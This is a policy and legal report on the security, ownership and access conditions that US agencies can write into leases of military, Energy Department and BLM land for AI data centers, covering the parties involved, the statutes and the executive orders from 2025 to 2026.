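# Security and Access Conditions in Leases for AI Computing Sites on Public Land

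## Public land, AI training clusters and the parties to a lease

Since 2025 the United States government has been offering companies long leases of public land to build artificial intelligence (AI) data centers on. The land lies on Army and Air Force bases and on sites of the Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories and plants. The two sides usually sign a ground lease, under which the tenant constructs the buildings at its own expense, owns them while the lease lasts, and returns the land at the end. The landlord agency, the public body that manages the land and signs the lease, collects rent in cash or in kind, for example as backup power for the base. It can also use the lease to set conditions on who may own the data center, enter it or use its computers.

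### What goes on the land

A training cluster, the most demanding installation a company can put on such a site, links thousands of AI chips so that they can train one model together. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that hold what the model has learned, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Companies also use these machines to run experiments and to serve finished models to the public. One site can run many such jobs for several users at once, as Epoch AI notes in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), so an agency cannot tell who is training what inside a data center from its ownership alone.

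*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) works through the figures for a campus that draws 200 megawatts, about as much electricity over a year as 170,000 American households use. Some 167 megawatts of that reaches the computers. A current Nvidia rack draws about 142 kilowatts, where a rack of ordinary servers often drew 5 to 10, so the campus has room for roughly 1,170 racks, or about 84,000 chips at 72 to a rack. The campus costs around $8.2 billion, of which $5.6 billion is for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the building and $0.4 billion for extra power infrastructure. A one-gigawatt campus comes to about $41 billion. This split matters when drafting a lease because about two-thirds of the value on the site is equipment that can be removed by truck, and often the tenant who signs the lease will not own it.

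The largest site that Epoch AI tracks, built for Amazon and the AI company Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, could supply about 1,037 megawatts to its computers in November 2026. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

The energy company SB Energy plans to build a 10-gigawatt campus on public land at Portsmouth, a former uranium enrichment plant in southern Ohio, and OpenAI has signed up for 8 gigawatts of computing load, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (2026). SB Energy had no data center in operation in August 2026, when reporters saw its draft stock market filing for The Wall Street Journal's *The $5.5 Billion Perk SoftBank’s Data-Center Venture Offered to Land OpenAI*.

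### Why companies want public land

The simplest attraction of public land is its acreage. The U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026) puts the project at Fort Bliss, Texas, at about 1,384 acres, all under one owner. Some parcels are much smaller. Among the land the Army offered in November 2026, TechRadar's *The US Army is handing out land for new AI data centers* lists 358 acres at Blue Grass Army Depot in Kentucky, crossed by a power line but without water mains, and 36 acres at Tooele Army Depot in Utah.

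Power matters more than acreage. In *AI Data Center Siting on Federal Lands* (2026), the policy research organization RAND modeled the cost of powering a one-gigawatt data center at 31 candidate sites. Nearly every military and Energy Department site lacked the generating capacity, and the energy infrastructure would cost about as much as the data center's construction. An old industrial site therefore offers mostly a head start on infrastructure. At Paducah, a former enrichment plant in Kentucky, the Department of Energy advertises existing transmission lines, water and fiber in *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026), but the plan still calls for 2 gigawatts of new gas-fired generation to support a 1.8-gigawatt campus.

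Leasing federal land may not speed up permitting, because the lease is itself a federal action and triggers an environmental review that a purely private project may escape. The Army wants that review finished before it signs. However, National Law Review's *U.S. Army Seeks Power Generation and Data Center Development at Nine Bases* (2026) points to less exposure to local land-use rules, and to bases under exclusive federal jurisdiction, where state and local regulators may have little say. These advantages have become more valuable as local opposition to data centers has grown. Cook (2026), in *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*, cites an August poll in which roughly three in five American adults opposed new data centers in their area.

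Another federal benefit, a published timetable for reviews, does not depend on public land. The Permitting Council's *PORTS Technology Campus is Latest to Gain FAST-41 Coverage* (2026) announced a timetable for the Portsmouth project, which the company had requested to help with the part of the project on private land.

How much an agency can ask of companies depends on how badly they want the land. In 2025 they seem not to have wanted it very badly. The first military offers had mixed results, and the National Law Review article attributes this to companies' wariness of federal restrictions when comparable private sites were available. Local opposition and the shortage of power have since improved the agencies' position, though it is not yet clear by how much.

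### A landlord's power and a regulator's power

A landlord agency's power comes from a contract that one tenant has agreed to, while a regulator's comes from a statute and extends to every company the statute covers, on any land, with or without the company's agreement. In its contract, the agency can ask for things that no general law requires of a data center. According to Holland & Knight's *Army's New SCI RFP Invites Power And Data Center Lease Proposals* (2026), the Army's latest offer requires majority American ownership and control, and emergency power for the base within an hour of a grid failure.

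The weakness of the arrangement is that a company that dislikes the terms can build on private land, where none of them apply. The agency also wants rent. Papers for an earlier Army offer stated an aim of maximizing the service's financial return, DefenseScoop reported. A condition that costs the tenant money will tend to lower the rent or reduce the number of bidders, so an agency that wants both top rent and tight security has to trade one against the other to some extent.

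The Army Corps of Engineers acts for the landlord at some data center sites and as a regulator at another. The Corps negotiates the leases for the data centers at Fort Bliss and at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, according to the U.S. Army. In those negotiations, it can bargain over anything the law allows a landlord to put in a lease. At Portsmouth, it is deciding on a construction permit for land that SB Energy owns. As a regulator there, it can consider only what the permitting law allows, which does not include who will rent the computers.

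Portsmouth also shows the geographic limits of a landlord's power. The Department of Energy (2026) describes a lease of federal land to an SB Energy affiliate to build the campus. SB Energy's permitting notice, *Portsmouth Data Center*, places the data center complex on about 2,700 acres of private land next to the federal site. The Permitting Council describes a mix of federal and private land. A clause that governs "the leased premises" would not apply beyond the property line, so a company with computers on both sides could do its most sensitive work on the private land. An agency in that position would need a survey map before it started drafting, and the tenant's promise to apply the same terms across the whole campus.

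### The chain of parties

The company that signs the lease is seldom the only one with a stake in the site, and it may not operate the computers. A large project can involve all of the following parties, though one company often has two or three of these roles.

| Party | What it does | Whom it normally contracts with |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord agency | Manages the public land and signs the ground lease | The lessee |
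| Lessee | Signs the ground lease; finances and owns the data center | The landlord agency, lenders, the operator, the main users |
| Lender | Lends money against the buildings and the income from them | The lessee |
| Operator | Runs the data center day to day | The lessee |
| AI developer | Trains or runs AI models on the site's computers | The lessee or a cloud reseller |
| Cloud reseller | Takes computing capacity in bulk and rents it out in smaller amounts | The lessee or an AI developer, and its own customers |
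| Compute customer | Rents computing capacity, usually from a distance | A cloud reseller, or whoever else controls the capacity |

Of the parties in the table, the landlord agency normally has a contract only with the lessee. Financing contributes to this. Van Nieuwerburgh describes how the industry increasingly separates the companies that use the computers from those that own the underlying assets, so that outside investors can fund the building.

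The Department of Energy's tenant at Portsmouth is an affiliate of SB Energy, which will build, own and operate the data center. OpenAI has 17 separate leases from SB Energy and is also an investor in the company, which is majority-owned by Japan's SoftBank. Nvidia is supplying the chips and has discussed financing OpenAI's purchase of them, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Locks In Lease for Huge Data Center in Ohio*. If that goes ahead, the most valuable equipment on the campus will belong to a company that has no contract with the department.

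According to the same article, if OpenAI leaves, SB Energy would look for another customer at the same price. If it found none, it would try to sell the site, and Nvidia would cover a shortfall in value of up to $105 billion once the first phase is complete. The financiers have therefore planned for a change of occupant, and a landlord agency that vetted only the first occupant would have to repeat the process for the next.

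An agency sometimes chooses its tenant before anyone knows who will use the computers. The Department of Energy picked the investment firm Brookfield for Paducah while Brookfield was still talking to possible users, according to WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant into an AI data* (2026). The Army's November 2026 offer leaves the lessee to find customers for all of the computing capacity. At the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, the engineering contractor Amentum is the lead company, and its partner DC BLOX provides the data center expertise. The user can even be a rival of the owner, as at the Colossus 1 data center, which Epoch AI lists as owned by SpaceXAI and used by Anthropic.

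An agency has a few ways to extend its control beyond its own tenant. It can reserve the right to approve a change of ownership or a transfer of the lease, as the Army does. It can also require a flow-down clause, which obliges the lessee to put the same duty into its own contracts, so that the operator owes it to the lessee, and the AI developer and any companies further down the chain owe it too. Pike County, where the Portsmouth site lies, tried a broader approach in the draft terms it published for its own agreement with SB Energy (Pike County, 2026). The draft defines "the Company" to include affiliates, owners, tenants, operators and successors. This makes the intention clear, but a definition does not by itself bind a company that never signed, so someone still has to write the duty into the contracts below.

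Everyone's right to be on the public land derives from the ground lease, so threatening to end that lease gives the agency leverage over every party down the chain. But the threat is hard to use because it affects parties who did nothing wrong as much as those at fault.

### What the conditions protect

Lease conditions on security and access protect four things, and the parties do not care about them equally.

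In most military leases, the host, which is the base, laboratory or plant around the data center, takes priority. Hundreds of construction workers and technicians will pass close to the host's work every day. In *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers?*, the U.S. Air Force promises to move the base fence where feasible so that the data center has its own entrance. Otherwise, the workers must meet the base's security requirements. Paducah has additional hazards because the Department of Energy stores uranium waste there and expects the cleanup to run until 2065.

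The chips at even a modest site are worth billions of dollars, so their owner has a strong reason to guard them whatever the lease requires. The model weights are harder to guard because a thief can copy them over a network without removing the original, and the AI developer may not notice for some time.

The last is the public, whom someone could harm by using the site's computers to train a model for, for example, attacking power grids or designing a pathogen. The White House's *President Biden Issues Executive Order to Advance U.S. Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, from January 2025, already called for tenants on federal sites to assess their models for security risks. Private incentives to protect the public are weaker than those to protect the other interests. A base commander will speak up for the base, and the owners of chips and weights stand to lose money if someone steals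 them. But nobody on the private side of the negotiation loses much directly when a paying customer does something dangerous with rented computers, so if the landlord agency does not raise the matter, probably no one will.

From here on, "misuse" means any of three things: theft of chips or model weights; use of the computers by a party that the law or the lease bars, whether it rents them openly or through a front company; and dangerous use by an authorized party. Guards and locks help prevent theft, and identity checks help keep out barred parties. Neither does much to prevent dangerous use by a party that has passed every check. The term excludes complaints about noise, water or electricity bills, however serious they are for the neighbors.

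### Chronology, January 2025 to November 2026

The program began under one president and continued under the next. The Department of Energy published its shortlist in *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* (2025), and the U.S. Army (2026) then offered land at four installations. When an agency "selects" a company, it usually means only that the two will negotiate. MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project* makes this point about Savannah River, and the Army made it about Fort Bliss and Dugway.

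| Date | Step and sites | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 14 January 2025 | President Biden's order on leasing Defense and Energy Department sites | White House |
| April 2025 | Energy Department names 16 candidate sites | MeriTalk |
| 23 July 2025 | President Trump's order on data center permits | U.S. Air Force |
| 24 July 2025 | Energy Department chooses Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River | Department of Energy |
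| September 2025 | Call for proposals: Savannah River | MeriTalk |
| 15 October 2025 | Air Force offer: Arnold, Edwards, McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst, Davis-Monthan and Robins | U.S. Air Force |
| November 2025 | Call for offers: Paducah | Department of Energy |
| January 2026 | Army offer: Fort Hood, Fort Bragg, Fort Bliss and Dugway | U.S. Army |
| March 2026 | Partnership announced: Portsmouth | Department of Energy |
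| 26 March 2026 | Companies selected: Fort Bliss and Dugway | U.S. Army |
| 20 July 2026 | Company selected: Savannah River | MeriTalk |
| 29 July 2026 | Companies selected: Paducah | Department of Energy |
| 19 November 2026 | Army offer: Fort Bragg, Fort Hood, Fort McCoy, Fort Rucker, Joint Base Lewis-McChord, Pine Bluff Arsenal, and the Blue Grass, Sierra and Tooele depots | Holland & Knight |

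## Which legal instrument carries the conditions

Before a company can build on federal land, the agency has to give it a legal right to be there, through a lease, an easement or a right-of-way grant. If the agency also wants to use the computers, it needs a purchase contract. The agency has limited choice among these instruments because the applicable law depends mostly on who manages the land. The military services lease under one statute and the Department of Energy under others, while the Bureau of Land Management (BLM), part of the Department of the Interior, grants rights of way. A drafter can still decide which optional powers to keep and what to put in a second contract.

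### Leasing military land

The legal authority for the military offers is section 2667 of title 10, printed in the U.S. Code's *Leases*. The services call a large commercial lease under this section an enhanced use lease. Congress first passed the section in 1956, according to the amendment history in Counsel Stack's *Leases*, and never added a list of security terms. The secretary of the service may lease on whatever terms the secretary thinks will promote the national defense or be in the public interest, which is broad enough to allow ownership limits, background checks and rules about who may rent the computers. Congress requires only one security clause, which lets the lessee build to commercial standards with protection against attack that suits the site and the work done there.

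A lease has to pass several tests before its conditions matter. The service must control the land, must not need it for the time being, and must not have classed it as excess, meaning that the agency no longer needs it at all. In effect, the service is keeping the land in case it wants it later, which is harder to claim for a data center leased for fifty years than for a hayfield leased for five.

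Under the text that FindLaw reproduces, the secretary must choose the lessee competitively if the lease runs for more than a year or is worth more than $100,000. Any data center lease will exceed both limits. The secretary can skip the competition by determining that the lease serves a public interest and that competition is impossible or would defeat that interest. The conditions belong in the solicitation, at least in outline, because bidders base their prices on the conditions they can see. If an agency adds an access rule after picking a winner, it has to bargain for the rule with a single company, and the losers may fairly complain that they would have bid differently.

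The lessee must also pay at least fair market value, as the secretary determines it, in cash or in kind. Strict security terms lower the rent, but they probably don't conflict with this rule, provided the appraiser takes the lease's restrictions into account. A lease that foreign-owned companies cannot hold is worth less than one without that restriction, and its market value is then the lower figure. But apart from special cases such as closing bases and schools, the service cannot forgo rent in return for better security.

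The military service leasing out the land can accept some security work as rent. The permitted in-kind payments include protecting, repairing and constructing facilities for the service, and supplying utilities. A 2024 amendment clarified that the work need not relate to the leased parcel, so a lessee could pay part of its rent by building the base a new gate. The statute also allows other services related to activities on the leased land, which seems broad enough to include computing time. The lessee's spending on guarding its own chips would be harder to count as rent. At least half of any cash rent is reserved for the base that earned it, so a base commander has some reason to prefer a higher rent to a stricter lease.

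The U.S. Code requires a report to the armed services committees of Congress before a military service signs a lease with an estimated market rent above $750,000 a year. Representative John Garamendi's *Amendment to H.R. 8800*, proposed in June 2026, would have added a much heavier requirement that the secretary of defense send Congress a certification at least 90 days before any agreement for a commercial data center. The certification would have covered limits on commercial use of the computers, physical security, supply chain risks and staff vetting, and confirmed that the military would not reasonably need the land for 50 years. Such a requirement looks unlikely for now, because the House committee dismissed Democratic amendments on data centers before approving the bill, according to E&E News' *House panel rejects data center, offshore drilling amendments to NDAA*.

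### What a long, irrevocable lease gives up

By default, a lease under Section 2667 may last no more than five years and must let the secretary revoke it at any time. Both defaults favor the government, but the secretary can depart from either by finding that doing so will promote the national defense or be in the public interest.

A military service needs one finding to sign a long lease and a separate finding to give up its right to cancel at any time. In theory, it could sign a lease for 50 years, the longest term Army solicitations allow (Doran, Morton and colleagues, *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land*, 2026), and keep the right to cancel. A bank is unlikely to lend billions of dollars on those terms, so a lessee that needs to borrow will want both findings.

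The second finding limits the agency much more. Suppose an intelligence service warns the landlord agency about a new investor in the lessee, on evidence that nobody can show in court. An agency that can revoke at will can end the lease without proof, even if the original drafter did not foresee the problem. Once the secretary has waived that power, the agency can end the lease only on grounds that the lease contains. It has to prove those grounds, usually after giving the lessee notice and a cure period (time to fix the breach).

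Each condition needs its own stated consequence. If a lease forbids renting computers to barred parties but does not make a violation grounds for termination, the agency may only be able to sue for damages. It would have trouble showing any, because a landlord loses no money when a barred party trains a model on the tenant's computers. A fifty-year lease signed in 2026 also runs until 2076, and nobody can write a list of termination grounds today that will still be adequate then.

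Congress let the secretary omit the power to revoke at any time, and nothing in the section appears to forbid keeping a narrower one. The lease could allow revocation in a declared emergency, or on a written national security determination made personally by the secretary, with compensation to the lenders on a fixed scale. Lenders can price a known payment more easily than an open-ended risk. Apart from the land, the right to revoke at will is probably the most valuable thing the agency has to trade, and the agency should get firm security terms in exchange for giving it up.

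### Energy Department land

The Department of Energy starts from nearly the opposite position. Its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025), which asked companies in April 2025 for their views on 16 sites, cites section 161(g) of the Atomic Energy Act and a provision of general federal property law as authority for leases and easements. Section 161, in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, lets the department lease property "as provided in this chapter." Paragraph (g) itself sets no maximum term or minimum rent and gives no right to revoke. The government can revoke a military lease unless the secretary gives up that right, but it may have no such right under an Energy Department lease unless the drafter writes one in.

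The department has a second leasing power, in section 7256 of the same title of the U.S. Code, for property at a facility that it is closing or reconfiguring. The government must have acquired the land, and the department must not need it. The lease can run for up to ten years, with an option to renew for longer if the secretary finds that this will promote national security or be in the public interest. The Environmental Protection Agency or a state official, depending on the site, must also agree that the land is fit to lease, but the department can proceed if it receives no answer within 60 days.

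The department cited the Atomic Energy Act for the former enrichment plants at Paducah and Portsmouth, although they seem well suited to leasing under section 7256. The reason may be that section 7256 sets a ten-year first term, which is short compared with the 20-year lease that OpenAI signed with SB Energy. Section 7256 does help a drafter concerned with security, because it lets the department accept less than market rent and count the lessee's work in protecting and maintaining the property as all of that rent. The department can therefore openly take less money in exchange for tighter security, which the military mostly cannot do.

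The department's other option is an easement, a right to use land for a stated purpose. Paragraph (q) of section 161 lets it grant one for any purpose it thinks advisable, if it finds that the grant is not incompatible with the public interest. The statute also lets the department cancel the easement if the holder breaks its terms, abandons it or leaves it unused for two years. However, the 2025 request relied on other provisions and did not mention paragraph (q), so the drafter should name the authority in the document and write out the grounds for forfeiture, even though the statute already lists them.

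The realty terms in the request were mostly about money. The private party would bear the costs and liabilities of construction and operation, pay for upgrades to transmission lines and other infrastructure, and handle state and local electricity rules. In-kind contributions might count toward its costs. The department listed no ownership or security terms there, and mentioned physical security and cybersecurity only in a question asking companies what difficulties they expected. The request was an early inquiry and bound nobody, but a lease based only on its listed terms would do little beyond protecting the department's budget.

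### Rights of way on BLM land

BLM manages about 245 million acres, mostly in twelve western states. In October 2026 there were 35 pending applications related to data centers on public land, according to TechRadar's *The US wants to fill thousands of acres of public land*. The Center for Western Priorities, an advocacy group critical of the plans, made the count from BLM's records. Seventeen of the applications were for data center campuses and 13 were for supporting infrastructure. One company, Copia, had submitted 16 proposals across five states, so there were fewer interested companies than applications.

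A right of way authorizes its holder to use public land for a specific facility. BLM's rules, in the eCFR's *Rights-of-Way Under the Federal Land Policy and Management Act*, are written mainly for pipelines, roads and power lines. They do not list data centers, which presumably fall under a catch-all for other necessary facilities in the public interest.

A business can hold a grant if it has the technical and financial means to build, run and remove the project and is authorized to do business in the state. There is no test of nationality or foreign control, so a foreign-owned company registered in Nevada could qualify. BLM does collect the information it would need for such a test. Applicants must name their affiliates and every shareholder with 3 percent or more of the shares, along with the votes those shareholders control. A later merger or change of control also needs BLM's written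 approval, because BLM's rules treat either one as a transfer of the grant.

BLM can add any conditions it determines to be in the public interest, and holders must hand over technical and financial records on request or risk losing the grant. BLM must also review every grant of 20 years or more in its twentieth year and every ten years after that, and it may change the terms as a result. The leasing statutes provide no such review, but drafters of leases on military or Energy Department land could add a similar one through a clause that reopens the security terms every ten years. The clause would partly make up for a waived right to revoke, though lenders would want limits on what the agency could change.

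BLM's rules define subleasing as letting another party use the holder's facility for its authorized purpose, possibly for a fee. That clearly covers an AI developer that takes over a data hall. It is much less clear whether it covers a compute customer who rents chips over the internet, so the grant should specify whether such rentals count as subleasing.

The only data center that the Bureau of Land Management (BLM) has approved shows the risk of adapting a grant made for something else. In June 2026 BLM authorized the Townsite project on 88.5 acres near Boulder City, Nevada, according to its *Approved Decision of Townsite Data Center*. It amended a solar farm's right of way and relied on the farm's 2023 environmental assessment. The city and environmental groups appealed. On September 1 the Interior Department's appeals board suspended the project, finding that the opponents would probably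 win because a data center differs from a solar farm in design, energy use and environmental effects. Beatty Wozniak's *Federal Government Stays First Data Center Project on Federal Lands* (2026) advises companies to allow 12 to 24 months for such appeals.

The grant also runs for only 27.5 years, while the company plans to operate for at least 50, according to the opponents' filing, the Center for Biological Diversity's *Notice of Appeal and Petition for Stay* (2026). An old grant is similarly mismatched to security needs, because its terms were meant for solar panels and anyone amending it has to add every rule about chips, customers and operators.

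### When the government buys something

Many federal security rules apply only when the government buys something, and under a ground lease it buys nothing. Doran and colleagues, lawyers at Perkins Coie, explain that if an agency becomes a customer of the data center, the Federal Acquisition Regulation and its defense supplement govern the contract. Typical clauses require incident reports, careful handling of government data, access for auditors and compliance with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, the Pentagon's scheme for checking contractors' computer security. The regulations prescribe these clauses, so the contracting officer does not have to negotiate for them. A government landlord that wants to be told of security breaches has to write that duty into the lease, define a breach and set a deadline for reporting it.

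The cybersecurity clauses apply to systems that handle the government's information, so a small purchase can't be relied on to secure the whole site. If the Army rented a tenth of the computers, the clauses would protect the systems that handle Army data but might not cover the nine-tenths in commercial use.

Nor can a military service slip a large purchase into the lease. Section 2667 forbids any lease that commits the department to paying more than $500,000 a year, which would buy very little of a site with billions of dollars of equipment. Beyond that, the service needs a separate contract. So do several other arrangements:

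- A flow-down clause reaches the operator, AI developer and cloud resellers only through the lessee, but a direct agreement lets the agency enforce the duty itself.
- Lenders will want the right to take over the lease if the lessee fails. A consent agreement should say that whoever takes over accepts the security conditions too.
- Buildings on adjoining private land, as at Portsmouth, need a contract with their owner.
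- Joint research, which could include government testing of AI models, fits better in a research agreement. The Energy Department can also use flexible "other transactions" for research and demonstration projects until September 30, 2030, under the text in PolicyRisk's *Contracts, Leases, Etc., with Public Agencies and Private Organizations and Persons*.

The lease should then make a serious breach of any of these contracts a breach of the lease. Otherwise a company could lose its government business for poor security and still keep the land. Conditions that must last as long as the data center belong in the lease, because a purchase contract will probably end decades earlier.

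Either document can require the lessee to certify its owners and customers each year. Doran and colleagues warn that false or incomplete certifications to the government can lead to liability under the False Claims Act or a ban from federal contracting. A lease with this requirement may therefore offer stronger protection than one that only forbids certain owners and customers.

### What enclave jurisdiction changes

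A federal enclave is land where the United States, rather than the state, has the main power to make law. The Constitution provides for this on forts, arsenals and similar places that the government bought with the state legislature's consent. Ownership alone does not create an enclave, and since 1940 the government has had to accept jurisdiction formally. One base can therefore contain parcels under exclusive federal jurisdiction, parcels where both governments make law and parcels that the United States only owns. On most Bureau of Land Management (BLM) land, state law applies unless it conflicts with federal law.

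The lease binds the lessee in the same way on all of these parcels, but the surrounding law differs. When a state cedes an enclave, its existing civil laws generally stay in force there, but laws it passes later do not apply unless Congress allows them or the state reserved the power. A 2026 state law on AI safety might therefore not apply to a data center on an arsenal that the state ceded in 1941. Congress has made some exceptions. States can tax a lessee's interest in military land under section 2667, and federal law adopts current state criminal law to fill gaps. Where no exception applies, the drafter can add a clause requiring the lessee to follow named state laws as if the land were outside the enclave.

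Jurisdiction also affects who can arrest people. Local police may have no authority on land under exclusive federal jurisdiction without an agreement. The Energy Department's armed guards can make arrests, but section 161 of the Atomic Energy Act limits them to enforcing the Act's own criminal provisions and laws about government property in certain agencies' custody. Stealing a private company's chips does not obviously fall under either, even inside a nuclear site. The agency should find out each parcel's jurisdictional status before drafting the lease, and the lease should name the police force that will respond to a theft.

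### Choosing the instrument

Only one or two of the first five rows will apply to a given piece of land. The last row also applies whenever the government plans to use the computers.

| Instrument | Longest term | Power to revoke | Security conditions it can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military lease (10 U.S.C. 2667) | 5 years, or longer on a finding; Army offers go up to 50 | At any time, unless waived by a finding; after that, only on grounds in the lease | Any that the secretary considers good for national defense or the public interest |
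| Energy Department lease (Atomic Energy Act, section 161(g)) | No limit in the paragraph | Only what the lease provides | Any that the parties agree; none automatic |
| Energy Department lease (42 U.S.C. 7256) | 10 years, with a longer renewal option on a finding | Only what the lease provides | Any that promote national security or the public interest; protecting the property can count as rent |
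| Energy Department easement (Atomic Energy Act, section 161(q)) | No limit in the paragraph | For breach, abandonment or two years without use | Any that the department thinks advisable |
| BLM right of way | No fixed limit for data centers; 50 years for energy plants | For breaches such as withholding records; BLM can also change the terms at year 20 and every 10 years after | Any in the public interest; disclosure of owners and approval of changes of control are automatic |
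| Purchase contract | Usually a few years | Usually at any time, with compensation; ends the purchase but not the lease | Cybersecurity, incident reports, data handling and audits, mainly for the government's own work |

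## What US agencies have demanded since 2025

Federal leasing laws let agencies choose most of the security conditions in their leases, and these conditions have varied widely since 2025. President Biden's order of January 2025 set the most, including government tests of the AI models on each site. President Trump revoked it before any company had bid under it, and the military offers that followed focused on rent, electricity and experience. In November 2026 the Army added strict terms on ownership, suppliers and cybersecurity, though apparently none on AI models.

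### The January 2025 order

Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), directed the secretaries of defense and energy each to look for at least three sites for a "frontier AI data center," defined as one that could train a model roughly as good as the best of its time. The secretaries were to invite bids by the end of March 2025 and announce the winners by the end of June.

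Section 4(e) would have required each bidder to describe the frontier training it planned for the site and propose "lab-security measures," meaning steps against physical attack, hacking and other threats to the data center and whatever it stored. The proposal would have had to include rules about which people and materials could enter.

Landlords rarely ask for a training plan, but this plan would have been useful. An agency that knows how the tenant intends to use the computers can match its security terms to that work and later compare the tenant's conduct with the plan. However, section 4 did not require the winner to follow its plan or report changes. A drafter who borrows the idea would need to attach the plan to the lease and require updates.

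The secretaries would have judged the bids on sixteen criteria in section 4(g). These included the bidder's funding sources, experience with comparable construction, internal governance, and security measures and ability to carry them out. The order did not weight the criteria, so a well-financed bid could have beaten a more secure one.

Under the lease terms in Section 4(h), the tenant had to follow federal standards for cyber, supply chain and physical security. The order listed model weights among the property to protect, covering both weights kept at the site and weights produced by work done there. A model trained at the site would therefore arguably have stayed covered after the tenant copied it to another building. The order left the choice of standards to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency, and to the AI Safety Institute,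 a body within NIST that evaluated advanced models.

The owner or operator of the data center also had to sign a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute. The two would together evaluate any model developed, run or stored on the site for risks to national security and other significant risks. The order set no standard for the models to meet and no consequence for a bad result. In many cases, it also placed the duty on the wrong company. At a site like Portsmouth, SB Energy would have signed the memorandum as owner and operator, while its customer, OpenAI, would have controlled the models.

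The order's terms on investors required the tenant to report money from anyone involved in building, owning or running the site, or in developing or using AI models there. The secretaries could then require the tenant to limit any person's involvement in these activities on national security grounds. Because the activities included using models, the secretaries could perhaps have excluded a compute customer as well as a shareholder. But they would have needed to know who the customers were, and the order required reports only about investors.

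Companies also had to commit to giving the government access to models from the site for national security work, on terms at least as favorable as market rates. They had to take part in recurring assessments of those models. An AI developer that owned and operated its data center had to buy a share of its advanced chips from American factories or plan how to make such chips usable.

The order required owners and operators to plan to offer startups and small firms computing capacity not needed for frontier training, on nondiscriminatory terms and with few barriers to entry. This requirement was in tension with security because identity checks are a barrier to entry, and the order did not explain how to reconcile the two.

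Section 4(i) gave the Department of Defense a year to write regulations protecting the computing hardware on its sites, with penalties for violations. The regulations had to include the high-impact standards of the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, the government's scheme for approving cloud services, and the department had to review them every year. The Energy Department was to impose much the same requirements as far as the law allowed.

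Because regulation would have set the penalties, the agency would not have had to prove a financial loss, which a landlord suing for damages must do. The annual review would also have kept the rules current without a new negotiation each time. But Section 4 contained no right to end a lease, so the grounds for termination would still have depended on whoever drafted each lease.

The order required the secretaries to impose nearly all of these terms only as far as their legal authority allowed and the national defense, national security or the public interest supported it. The terms never became lease clauses, and they are now best read as a checklist.

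### The July 2025 replacement

President Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, through Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). A legal commentary on Mondaq describes the old order as a source of diversity, equity, inclusion and climate requirements. The old order had tied the land to new clean power and high labor standards, and the revocation removed these conditions and the security terms.

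President Trump's new order on data centers is mostly about faster permitting and financial support. It directs agencies to fast-track permits and to support projects through loans, grants, tax incentives and purchase agreements, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *President Trump Orders Expedited Permitting for Data Centers*. The law firm Akin Gump adds that the order expands access to federal land.

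The two orders also use different criteria for the data centers they cover. The Biden order selected data centers by the AI models they could train. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) describes "qualifying projects" that include data centers needing more than 100 megawatts of new load. Breaking Defense's *Air Force offers federal land for private-sector AI data centers* notes that a project can qualify without a direct connection to national defense. An electricity threshold is easy to check, but it gives an agency no reason to ask what the computers will be used for.

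After the revocation, agencies were no longer instructed to demand security terms, but they kept the legal power to do so. The revocation came before the Energy Department issued its first solicitation in September 2025 and the Air Force followed in October, so nobody knows whether companies would have accepted model evaluations as a condition of leasing the land.

### The Energy Department's four sites

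The Energy Department asked for proposals at Idaho National Laboratory in early September 2025, at Oak Ridge and Savannah River on September 30, and at Paducah on October 31, according to Perkins Coie. Different offices wrote the solicitations, so a term at one site does not necessarily apply at the others. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, issued the one for Savannah River, for example.

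At Oak Ridge, the Department of Energy (2025) considered foreign ties in deciding who could bid. Its request prohibits "entities of concern," broadly organizations whose foreign ties the government considers risky, and includes a section on the transparency of foreign connections and a due diligence review. Some screening of foreign influence therefore continued after the revocation, a year before the Army's stricter version.

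The Department of Energy addressed its Idaho request to U.S. companies (*Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects*, 2025). That label alone does little to exclude foreign-owned firms, because an American subsidiary of a foreign group can also call itself a U.S. company. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the request offered up to 100,000 acres and sought well-capitalized developers who could bring operators and energy suppliers together. Holland & Knight (2025) explain that the department would provide no funding through the request and wanted the rent mainly in cash. The tenant would pay for everything from design to decommissioning.

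The department had expected it could select partners by the end of 2025, according to Idaho National Laboratory. It chose Amentum for Savannah River and Brookfield for Paducah in July 2026. Portsmouth, where SB Energy is building the department's largest project, was not one of the four sites.

### The Air Force's offers

In October 2025 the Air Force offered 3,101 acres on five bases, two-thirds of them at Edwards in California. The Department of the Air Force's *Request for Lease Proposal for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Data Center Development* (2025) set minimums of $500 million in investment and 100 megawatts. Breaking Defense reported that at least 100 megawatts had to go to AI work such as training models, running them or generating synthetic data.

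The Air Force was strictest about experience. It required bidders to have developed at least three AI data centers in the previous three years, each drawing more than 100 megawatts of new contracted power. SB Energy, which had no data center in operation in August 2026, would have failed this test on its own record. The test measures a company's ability to build data centers, but a company that finishes them on time may still guard them badly. With little extra effort, a drafter could also ask bidders about security breaches and audit findings at the same three sites.

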